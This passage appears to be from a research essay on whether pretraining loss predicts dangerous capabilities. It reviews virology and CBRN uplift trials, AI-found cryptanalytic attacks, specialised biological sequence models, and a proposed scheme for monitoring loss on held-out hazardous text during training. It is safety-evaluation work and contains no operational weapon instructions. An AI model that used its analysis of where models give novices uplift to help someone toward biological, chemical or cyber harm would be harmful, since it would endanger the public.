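These correlations are high compared with those between pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks in the study, which averaged 0.675, although a score that combines 12 tests is less noisy than a single test and should correlate better with other measures. If the underlying scores are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.875 means that, for two models picked at random, the one with the higher general capability score also scores higher on the biology proxy about 85% of the time.

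The study didn't measure pretraining loss, so the link to loss takes another step. Huang, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.95 between loss on related text and benchmark scores. Two strong correlations that share a variable put a lower limit on the third. In absolute terms, with $L$ for loss, $G$ for general ability and $H$ for hazardous knowledge,

$$r_{LH} \ge r_{LG}\,r_{GH} - \sqrt{(1-r_{LG}^2)(1-r_{GH}^2)}$$

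If the correlations of 0.95 and 0.875 held for the same set of models, the correlation between loss and hazardous knowledge would be at least 0.68. This figure is rough because the two studies used different models and different kinds of correlation. Still, someone in 2024 could probably have used average loss to rank a varied set of open models quite well by their knowledge of the subjects in WMDP.

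### Later data across models

Newer and larger comparisons also find a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a recent set of frontier models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models, but from only five benchmarks, all of which test academic knowledge, mathematics or programming.

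A more varied set of tests gives a lower figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one index. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captures about half the variance in the data behind the index. In a smaller set of benchmarks, Epoch AI still finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, which falls only to 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

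The index assumes that each model $m$ has a single capability, $C_m$. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the predicted score on benchmark $b$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise once models approach that difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses the same single-number approach, found that it predicted most scores well but missed some cases of specialisation, where one model was better at some kinds of task and another at others.

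Models' performance on one skill can be almost unrelated to their performance on another. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, though perhaps from as few as five models. Text prediction can also be only moderately related to other abilities. An earlier factor analysis, reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found separate factors for language modelling and comprehension, with a correlation of 0.43 between them. Comprehension was more closely related to the logarithm of the number of parameters, at 0.70.

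This newer work includes few weapons-related tests. Epoch AI's general index, for example, contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to build a separate cyber index. The 2025 and 2026 data therefore support the argument's first claim, that general ability exists and is measurable, much better than its second, that dangerous skills follow it.

### Correlation across models and cause within one

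The models in these comparisons probably learned from broadly similar web text, most of it not filtered to remove weapons content. More training compute made them better at ordinary tasks and let them learn rarer facts from that text. In the simple model above, $s$ and $k$ rose together. We can't tell from such a sample how much the hazardous text itself contributed, because all the models were trained on much the same hazardous text.

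The correlation between general ability and dangerous skills may not hold when a developer changes the training mixture. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data lost biology knowledge but little general ability. A developer can also lower a model's average loss by adding computer code to the mixture, but the correlation across models is no reason to expect that model to then know more virology.

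The correlation is also weaker among models of similar ability. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, which inflates the correlation between benchmarks. Suppose hazardous knowledge and general ability have a correlation of 0.88 across a wide range of models. Among models whose general ability varies only a fifth as much, with the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would fall to about 0.35. Regulators and developers mostly need to make this harder comparison, between a new frontier model and the previous one.

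It is an open question whether the general factor reflects a single underlying cause. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations, "deep" and "contingent", which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep explanation, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, developers work on each skill separately because customers want all of them, and scores rise together because the same companies pay for all the work.

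Developers don't sell help with nerve agents, so if the contingent explanation is right, dangerous skills should improve only where they overlap with skills that developers do sell, such as programming or biomedical research. Average loss would then be a better signal of hacking ability than of chemical weapons ability.

Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent explanation in the second-largest component of its data, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were strong at agentic tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which matched Anthropic's apparent priorities. However, the component was only borderline significant. Extreme specialisation is possible, since AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Epoch AI suggests testing the question with an unusual benchmark that no developer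 has trained for. Tests of weapons knowledge might work, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

### Virology in tests and in the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, measures something closer to a dangerous skill than WMDP does. Virology experts wrote its 279 questions about laboratory methods and failed experiments, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 172 of the questions require images. Each question presents four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out all the correct ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and about 0.1% with ten. The test requires both kinds of ability in the simple model, since the details of virology protocols are rare knowledge and diagnosing a failed experiment takes reasoning.

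Experts find the test hard even in their own fields. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's general-purpose reasoning model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. This is good evidence that a general model can acquire a specialised and potentially dangerous skill. It doesn't show how much of the skill came from general reasoning, because o3 may also have been trained on a lot of virology text.

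In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use such skills. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered questions from six biology and general benchmarks, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. A separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks, each under one of these two conditions. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts without models scored 31.0%. Across all tasks, access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

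The one benchmark without any gain, a long virology design task, helps separate knowledge from reasoning. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. Novices without models scored 58.2% and those with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper changed the task from finding the relevant literature to interpreting it. If so, the models may have helped on the other benchmarks mainly by providing knowledge, at least for people who can read a paper once they have it. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

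The largest laboratory trial found much less uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier language models. Participants worked without guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus common in gene therapy, not a dangerous one. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

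Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These were too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction on that measure. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

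Novices in the trial may have failed partly because they chose the wrong materials or method, and not only because they lacked hands-on skill, which a model can't supply in text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, examines the transcripts and notebooks of participants who had used models, focusing on the DNA assembly task. Before any lab work, participants had to choose two DNA fragments from a set of 17 and pick a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer by examining the sequences. The original study counted 56 people as having requested the right fragments, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and method that could have worked. Since 12 people succeeded, the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%, instead of 21%.

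To choose the fragments, participants had to reason carefully about sequences they already had. The models often got this reasoning wrong, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes. This supports the view that dangerous skills depend on general ability, since better reasoning may be enough to produce more uplift in a later trial. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, hands-on experience is a weaker obstacle than the trial's main result suggests, but pretraining loss still can't measure it.

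### One model and four kinds of weapon

An uplift study at Amazon comes close to holding general ability constant because it tested a single model on four hazards. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some had the model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan with the search engine and revised it the next day with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which group had written them.

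The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model improved both new and revised plans on the same measure, and each improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The quality of the model's instructions didn't predict this outcome. Experts rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but in only 19% of the biological and 26% of the nuclear ones.

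Gupta and colleagues conclude that uplift in a given domain "cannot be predicted from general benchmarks alone". Their results support this, although the model's knowledge may not be the only reason for the differences in uplift. The scenarios differed in difficulty, the participants had different backgrounds, and a search engine may be more useful for some weapons than for others. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are expert guesses about what would have worked. But each of these complications is also a reason not to infer uplift from a general measure such as average loss. After the company changed the model's training and content filters, the model no longer met the standard for material uplift in a repeat of the study.

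### An attack found by reasoning

Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, is the clearest example of a potentially dangerous skill that depends mostly on reasoning. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a general model, found a new attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that could be found efficiently.

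Several copies of the model worked together, reviewing the literature, reasoning about the mathematics and running computational experiments. A researcher who wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography gave them occasional nontechnical direction. After about 60 hours of work, costing roughly $100,000, they had found a usable symmetry and checked the attack. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. It didn't endanger anyone, because no one had deployed HAWK, but the same kind of work could endanger people if it were done on a cipher in use.

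The model can't have learned the attack from its training text, because no one had published it. It needed background in lattice cryptography, but it could read published papers as it worked, so some of that background didn't have to come from pretraining. In the simple model, search tools had raised $k$ and the difficulty lay in $s$. Loss on cryptography papers would have measured how well the model knew the field, which is only a precondition for discovering something new in it.

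Other models have similar skills. On CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 full-strength ones (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. General ability was evidently necessary for that progress, but the skill went from absent to expert in only a year, and a smooth loss curve doesn't show when this will happen.

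### Ability gained after pretraining

Some of a model's ability comes from what developers do after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program, a grader or automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. They also give models tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code. And they let models reason at length before answering, so a model can try an approach, check it and start again. Pretraining loss is fixed before any of this happens, so neither the average loss nor the loss on hazardous text reflects what the model gains.

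The second attack in Anthropic's account shows how much results can improve without any change to the model. A researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The first runs failed, and the model concluded that there was nothing easy to find. After the researcher pointed out that models tend to assume such problems are impossible, the model rewrote the instructions and software its copies were using. Over the following days, with a few more prompts and about a billion tokens of output, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Neither a safety test that stopped after the first runs nor any measure of pretraining loss would have revealed this ability.

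Cybersecurity tests give a rough measure of how much models improve when they can use more tokens. Researchers estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts need for the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours for tasks it completes half the time. When the testers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, its time horizon rose to 10.5 hours. The paper estimates that time horizons have doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the increase equals about ten months of progress. This probably exaggerates the effect of the higher limit, because rerunning the failures also gave the model a second attempt at them.

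The trend sped up when models trained to reason arrived. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the time horizon at an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since such models emerged in late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Some of the acceleration may come from better pretraining, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning distinguish these models from their predecessors.

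Versions of the same model can also differ in dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. It found that the version of Claude Mythos Preview released to partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. An earlier internal version was only about as capable as GPT-5.5, which was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference, but further reinforcement learning is a plausible cause. If so, two versions with the same pretraining loss differed by several months of progress in a dangerous skill.

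Pretraining probably still limits how much later training can add, since a model that knows nothing about programming would rarely produce a working exploit for reinforcement learning to reward. But when developers improve post-training, the relationship between pretraining loss and ability changes, and a forecast based on the old relationship will be too low.

### What the average can predict

The table sorts capabilities by what seems to limit them in current general models. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, since no study has tested average loss against all of these skills.

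| Capability | What mainly limits it | Does average loss predict it roughly? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the textbook science behind a weapon | General knowledge | Yes |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Programming and reasoning | Yes, if later training and token budgets stay the same |
| Discovering a new attack on a cipher | Long chains of reasoning | Only that it is becoming more likely |
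| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Both rare knowledge and reasoning | Yes, if the developer hasn't filtered or added biology text |
| Recalling details from a few papers on one pathogen | Rare knowledge | No |
| Helping a novice succeed in a laboratory | Quality of advice and the novice's own skill | No |

"Roughly" here means to within an order of magnitude. For hacking, average loss might distinguish a model that can do tasks that take a few minutes from one that can do tasks that take several hours. It couldn't distinguish a model that can do three-hour tasks from one that can do ten-hour tasks, because giving the same model a larger token budget can make that difference. For virology, average loss might distinguish a model that knows less than a student from one that can compete with specialists, as long as both were trained on similar text.

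## Specialised models and general frontier models

Among models trained on similar text, general ability predicts knowledge of virology fairly well. But a developer can train a small model mostly on one field. If it can match a general model many times its size in that field, a narrow dangerous capability doesn't require a low average loss or much training compute. Anyone who monitors only those two figures would then miss some dangerous models. The best evidence comes from harmless fields such as medicine, law and chemistry.

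### Continued pretraining

Developers usually make a specialised model by continued pretraining. They take a finished general model and train it further on text from one field, still predicting the next token. The model has already learned grammar, general facts and some of the field, so it needs far less text than a new model would. The compute for this further training is still about $6ND$, but $D$ counts only the new tokens.

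Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, adapted three general models to German medicine. They filtered a German web corpus down to 7.3 million medical documents (about 9.5 billion tokens) and trained each model on them twice. They then blended each trained model with the original to restore its ability to follow instructions. The table gives average accuracy on four German medical tests.

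| Model | Parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.3 billion | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small | 23.6 billion | 71.9% | 74.9% |

The adapted Qwen model closed about half of its gap with the unadapted Mistral Small, which is three times larger. It came within 1.5 points on anatomy but was still 14.6 points behind on medical exam questions. Mistral Small also improved with the same training, so a specialised model's advantage may last only until somebody adapts a larger model.

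The extra training for the Qwen model took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. In *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) put the original pretraining of many leading open models, including Qwen's, at 4 to 30 trillion tokens. The extra training therefore used at most 0.5% of the compute needed to train the same model from scratch. It would cost about $3,000 at the chip price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume for their own models.

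A comparison with equal compute shows that the choice of text matters as well as the extra training. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web text. They trained one set of models on 58 billion tokens of general text once, and others on 8.4 billion tokens of legal, medical or accounting text seven times. The specialised models gave higher probabilities to the correct answers on professional exams in their fields. In law, the 14-billion-parameter specialised model reached its best result after 12.6 billion tokens. This was better than the general model's best result and took 4.3 times less compute to reach. At 1.5 billion parameters the reduction was only 1.6-fold, although the researchers had expected larger models to benefit less from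 specialising.

Code Llama is an earlier example. Malaquias Junior and colleagues note that its 7-billion-parameter version, after further training on 500 billion tokens of code, matched the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on programming tests. The extra training took about a fortieth of the compute used to pretrain the larger model. The smaller model's total training, including its original pretraining, took about an eighth.

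Seto and colleagues showed one reason that specialising works by training a tiny model to memorise two artificial phone books. When the training budget was limited and the books didn't overlap, the best results came from using 20% to 40% of the budget to train on both books together, then splitting the model into two copies and training each on one book. Longer joint training eventually reduced accuracy to zero. If the two books were identical, joint training was always better. Specialising therefore helps most when fields share little, because each model can use its limited capacity for one of them. From experiments with real web text divided into 16 subjects, they estimate that a single general model could need up to 50 times as much data to match 16 specialists of the same size. That figure doesn't show how the specialists would compare with one much larger model.

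Specialising can also make a model worse at other things. The legal specialists did worse than the general models on Portuguese exams in other subjects. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), which describes a medical model, reports that it was hard to improve the medical ability of well-trained general models through further training without reducing their general ability. A specialist's loss on the original mixture of text could therefore rise while its ability in its own field improves, so judging by average loss could make the more dangerous of two models look less capable.

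### Medicine

Early medical models often did worse than general ones. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared ten medical models with the general models they were built from, choosing the best prompts for each. On questions about clinical notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models did better in 26.7% of cases and significantly worse in 56.7%. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that open medical models beat general ones of the same size on clinical reasoning, but GPT-4 beat them all.

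MedGemma, which Google released in 2025, is a stronger specialist. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 3, the general model it was built from, and with much larger commercial models.

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 74.9% | 86.2% | 93.9% |
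| Harder expert questions (MedXpertQA, text only) | 15.7% | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| Virology questions from MMLU | 51.2% | 53.6% | 56.0% |
| Microscope images of tissue | 42.2% | 71.6% | 42.7% |
| Photographs of the retina | 20.3% | 75.3% | 27.7% |
| Photographs of skin | 66.9% | 71.7% | 81.0% |

Specialising helped on text but didn't make up for the difference in size. MedGemma's text scores also benefited from extra computation when answering. MedGemma did far better than the larger model on two kinds of image, although it had trained on images from the same sources. The 27-billion-parameter version still led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6 and 13 points on two collections of chest X-rays that it hadn't trained on.

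The virology questions are the closest to a hazardous subject, but the models' scores on them barely differ. Even OpenAI's o3 scored only 56.0% on them, though it outperformed most virologists on the much harder Virology Capabilities Test. The virology questions may therefore be a poor measure of how much virology a strong model knows.

MedGemma's advantage doesn't extend to every medical image. *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) tested models on wound photographs they hadn't seen. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, while neither version of MedGemma did better than plain Gemma 3.

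Studies comparing commercial medical tools with general models have produced conflicting results. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh et al., 2025) found that three general models beat two tools sold to doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel et al., 2026), 149 physicians compared answers without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 25 percentage points, while none of the three newer general models won more comparisons than it lost.

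*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes weaknesses in both results. In the published version of the first study, general models may have seen the answers to the benchmark questions during training, though they also did better on a separate set of 100 questions from physicians. In the second, OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians, and the questions came mainly from its own users. Neither study isolates the effect of training on medical text, because the tools are products with their own sources and engineering. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* similarly warns about comparing models that differ in size and generation as well as specialisation. Comparing a specialised model with its own base model is more informative.

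### Chemistry and materials

Small specialised models have done better against frontier models in chemistry, where software can check many of the answers. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a version of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small trained with reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems, such as proposing a molecule with a given formula or predicting the product of a reaction. On molecular design, ether0 beat human experts and the frontier models of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters, had succeeded less than 1% of the time on many of the training tasks. *Chem-R* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model beat both ether0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across a range of chemistry tests.

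The final phase of training ether0 used 384 high-end chips for four days, which comes to about $147,000 at the same price per chip-hour. The developers did no further pretraining on chemistry text, so pretraining loss reflects none of the model's gain in chemistry.

More recently, on the materials science test in *FrontierMat* (2026), domain training raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.7% to 55.4%. That is about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53.7% (95% confidence interval 48.9% to 58.4%). The specialised model seems to come from the same project as the test, which may have given it an advantage. Still, its gain of nearly 19 points over its base model shows that size can be a poor guide to a model's ability in a particular field when a developer trains it for that field.

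A specialised model can be smaller when its task has fewer possible answers. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters was trained to sort one hospital's patient requests and could do little else. It beat two 7-billion-parameter models at this task, though neither had been trained on that hospital's data.

### Models of biological sequences

Some specialised models don't process text. ESM3 and ESM-2 (the design used in the protein filtering experiment) predict amino acids. ESM-2 is trained to fill in hidden amino acids using the sequence on both sides. Evo 2 models DNA, predicting each base from those before it.

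The losses of protein and DNA models can't be compared with a text model's. Guessing uniformly among the 20 standard amino acids gives a loss of $\ln 20$, or 3.00 nats. Guessing among the four DNA bases gives $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, and guessing among Qwen2.5's vocabulary of about 152,000 text tokens gives 11.9 nats. A loss of 1.3 nats would therefore be barely better than guessing for a DNA model but excellent for a text model. Converting to bits per byte wouldn't help, since a base and a letter of English carry different kinds of information.

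Training compute can at least be compared as a count of operations, which the table estimates as $6ND$ from each model's size and amount of training data. *NABench* (2025) gives the amount of training data for the smaller Evo 2 model, and *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) gives the size of the full Evo 2 dataset. The estimate for the larger model assumes one pass through that dataset.

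| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 design, as trained by Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 315 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 2.1 trillion | 9 × 10²² |
| Chinchilla (text) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40 billion | 8.8 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ |

EvolutionaryScale reports that its largest ESM3 model has 98 billion parameters and took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That model and the largest Evo 2 model both exceed the 10²³ FLOP threshold that a former US policy set for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but they used far less compute than a text model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

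These models can make predictions that text models aren't trained to make. To estimate the effect of a mutation, a researcher hides one position in a protein and compares the probabilities the model gives to the new and original amino acids:

$$\text{score} = \ln p(\text{new}) - \ln p(\text{original})$$

A low score suggests that the change would disrupt the protein. The model can make this estimate without laboratory measurements of that protein. Its internal activity can also help predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Other sequence models can generate new proteins or stretches of DNA.

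The developers of two of these models left some viral data out of training. Maiwald and colleagues note that Evo 2's data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, the public version of ESM3, excludes a large set of viral proteins. But *NABench* also lists LucaVirus, a model trained on viral genomes. The effect of these exclusions may not last, since later training restored the lost performance in the protein filtering experiment.

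Size is also a poor guide to a specialised model's ability in a field that its training data barely covers. In *ViroBench* (2026), the Evo 2 model with 1 billion parameters matched the real sequence 26.9% of the time on short viral coding sequences, and the comparable model with 40 billion matched it 27.2% of the time. Choosing randomly among the four bases would give about 25%. The larger model did about twice as well on a separate measure of success, but anyone estimating its ability with viruses from its size or compute would probably have expected much more.

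### Are sequence models dangerous alone?

Maiwald and colleagues warn that someone could misuse specialised biological models to help design new pathogens. Developers typically release these models for anyone to download. The models are also small, so they would attract little attention if scale were the only warning sign.

A sequence model returns probabilities or sequences, not a plan. Its user has to know which biological question to ask, prepare suitable data, run the software, and recognise when the output is worthless. Someone then has to test the prediction in a laboratory, because a plausible sequence may not work. These tasks require knowledge of biology, computing skills and practical experience, so a novice with only a sequence model would probably get very little from it.

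An expert team with a laboratory might get much more from a sequence model than a novice would. The model could reduce the number of experiments the team needs or let it attempt designs that would otherwise be too difficult. The largest developers' safety policies focus mainly on people with limited expertise. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, reports a consensus on measuring help to these users. Some companies also set thresholds for help to experts, but there was no similar consensus on those. The claim that sequence models are dangerous on their own is therefore weak for novices and unsettled for experts.

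A general model acting as an agent could supply some of the missing expertise by reading the scientific literature, writing code, running the specialised model and explaining the results to the user. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, found that general and specialist models working together did significantly better than either kind alone on three clinical tasks. Those tasks were harmless, and the system could call on a clinician when it was uncertain, but the same division of labour could work elsewhere in biology.

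In the earlier formula for a project's chance of success, the specialised tool raises $k$, the chance of having the rare knowledge, and the general model raises $s$, the chance of good help with each ordinary step. A general model can therefore become more dangerous when somebody else releases a better specialised tool, even though the model's pretraining loss hasn't changed. The user would still need laboratory access, materials and practical skill, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that information alone may not overcome those obstacles.

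### Comparison by capability

Specialised models come closest to frontier models on recall and classification. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, compared with 80.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had one of the highest scores on multiple-choice questions. It was further behind on writing management plans, scoring 81.7% compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Small models have more trouble with tasks that take many steps. Sellergren and colleagues had models play a doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and makes a diagnosis. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma struggled to follow the instructions, and so did the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, despite its medical training. The 27-billion-parameter MedGemma, however, did better than human physicians on one version of the task.

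Even frontier models are much better at recall than at completing a whole case. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met the test's strict standard for the whole case in only 29.4%. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 51.4% and 0.6%. Opus 5 was less than twice as likely to give the right diagnosis but about 49 times as likely to meet the whole-case standard. The earlier formula predicts this pattern for tasks with many steps.

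| Capability | Which kind of model does better | Is scale a useful guide? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of expert facts | General frontier models on broad tests, though specialists can come close | Roughly, unless a developer has trained a model for the field |
| Prediction from sequences | Sequence models | No, because ability depends heavily on which sequences are in the data |
| Practical troubleshooting | Probably general frontier models | Yes, but the evidence on specialists is thin |
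| Multi-step planning | General frontier models | Yes, if later training and tools are similar |

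## Measuring loss on hazardous text during training

A developer who wants to know whether a model is learning virology can measure its loss on virology text alone. Hazardous text then makes up all of the measurement instead of 0.03% of it. The method works for both small specialised models and large general ones. It gives results during training, when the developer can still change the data or tighten security.

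### Five steps

First, the developer collects text about the hazard and keeps it out of training. The collection can be fairly small. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so Ajroldi and colleagues' estimate for a much larger sample suggests that about 135 papers as long as those in the WMDP corpus would give an error of about 0.02 nats, if the papers vary no more than ordinary text does. With an error that small, the developer could detect a change of 0.2 nats. Each topic needs its own collection and score, because a single loss for all of virology can mostly reflect one family of viruses.

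Next, the developer searches the training data for copies of those documents and removes them. Other documents that state the same facts can stay, because the developer wants to find out whether the model has learned the facts from them.

The third step is to score checkpoints, which are copies of the model that developers save at intervals during training. The developer runs each checkpoint over the held-out text and records the probability it gives to each token, without adjusting the model's parameters. Scoring takes about a third as much compute per token as training. In a run on 15 trillion tokens, scoring a million tokens at each of 100 checkpoints would add about two millionths to the total compute.

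The developer then needs something to compare the scores with. Earlier models provide a reference curve, which might have the same form as the scaling law for average loss:

$$\hat{L}_h(C) = E_h + k_h\,C^{-\gamma_h}$$

Here $\hat{L}_h$ is the expected loss on the hazardous text at training compute $C$. The developer fits the floor $E_h$, the amplitude $k_h$ and the exponent $\gamma_h$ to that text alone.

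Last, before the run starts, the developer sets the levels that trigger full testing. One trigger should be a domain loss well below the curve, which suggests that the model has learned more about the hazard than its scale would explain. Another should be a large enough total improvement since the last fully tested model. Without this second trigger, a model could follow the curve exactly and become much more dangerous than its predecessor without being fully tested.

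The first trigger also has to allow for chance. Ten topics and 50 checkpoints give 500 comparisons. If these were independent, a trigger set two standard deviations below the curve would go off by chance about 11 times, and one set at three standard deviations would go off less than once on average. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so in practice false alarms would come in clusters.

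### Which loss to measure

The simplest choice is the raw domain loss,

$$L_h = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is one of the $n$ tokens in the hazardous text and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. This loss is easy to compute, but it falls whenever a model gets better at scientific prose or at biology in general.

Subtracting the loss on matched harmless text, $L_m$, removes much of the general improvement:

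$$D = L_h - L_m$$

A reasonable match for papers on a dangerous human virus might be papers from the same journals on viruses that infect only bacteria. If the loss falls by 0.2 nats on the first set and 0.15 on the second, $D$ falls by 0.05. But if the model improves equally on both sets, $D$ stays the same, even though the model's better knowledge of virology could help an attacker. $D$ is therefore more useful for finding what has changed than for deciding whether a model is safe.

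A developer can also measure loss only on the tokens that carry facts. If $F$ is the set of tokens that experts have marked as decisive,

$$L_F = -\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t \in F}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

In the earlier example of dilution within a document, $L_F$ would fall by 4 nats while the domain loss fell by only 0.2. But measuring $L_F$ requires experts to mark the tokens, which is slow and depends on their judgement.

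Questions with known answers avoid the marking. For $Q$ questions, where question $q$ has a correct answer $a_q$ that is $|a_q|$ tokens long, the average loss on correct answers is

$$L_A = -\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\frac{1}{|a_q|}\ln p(a_q \mid q)$$

This loss can fall just because the model has learned what exam answers look like. Evaluators can check for this by also measuring the loss on a plausible wrong answer to each question. If the model has learned only the style, the loss should fall on both answers.

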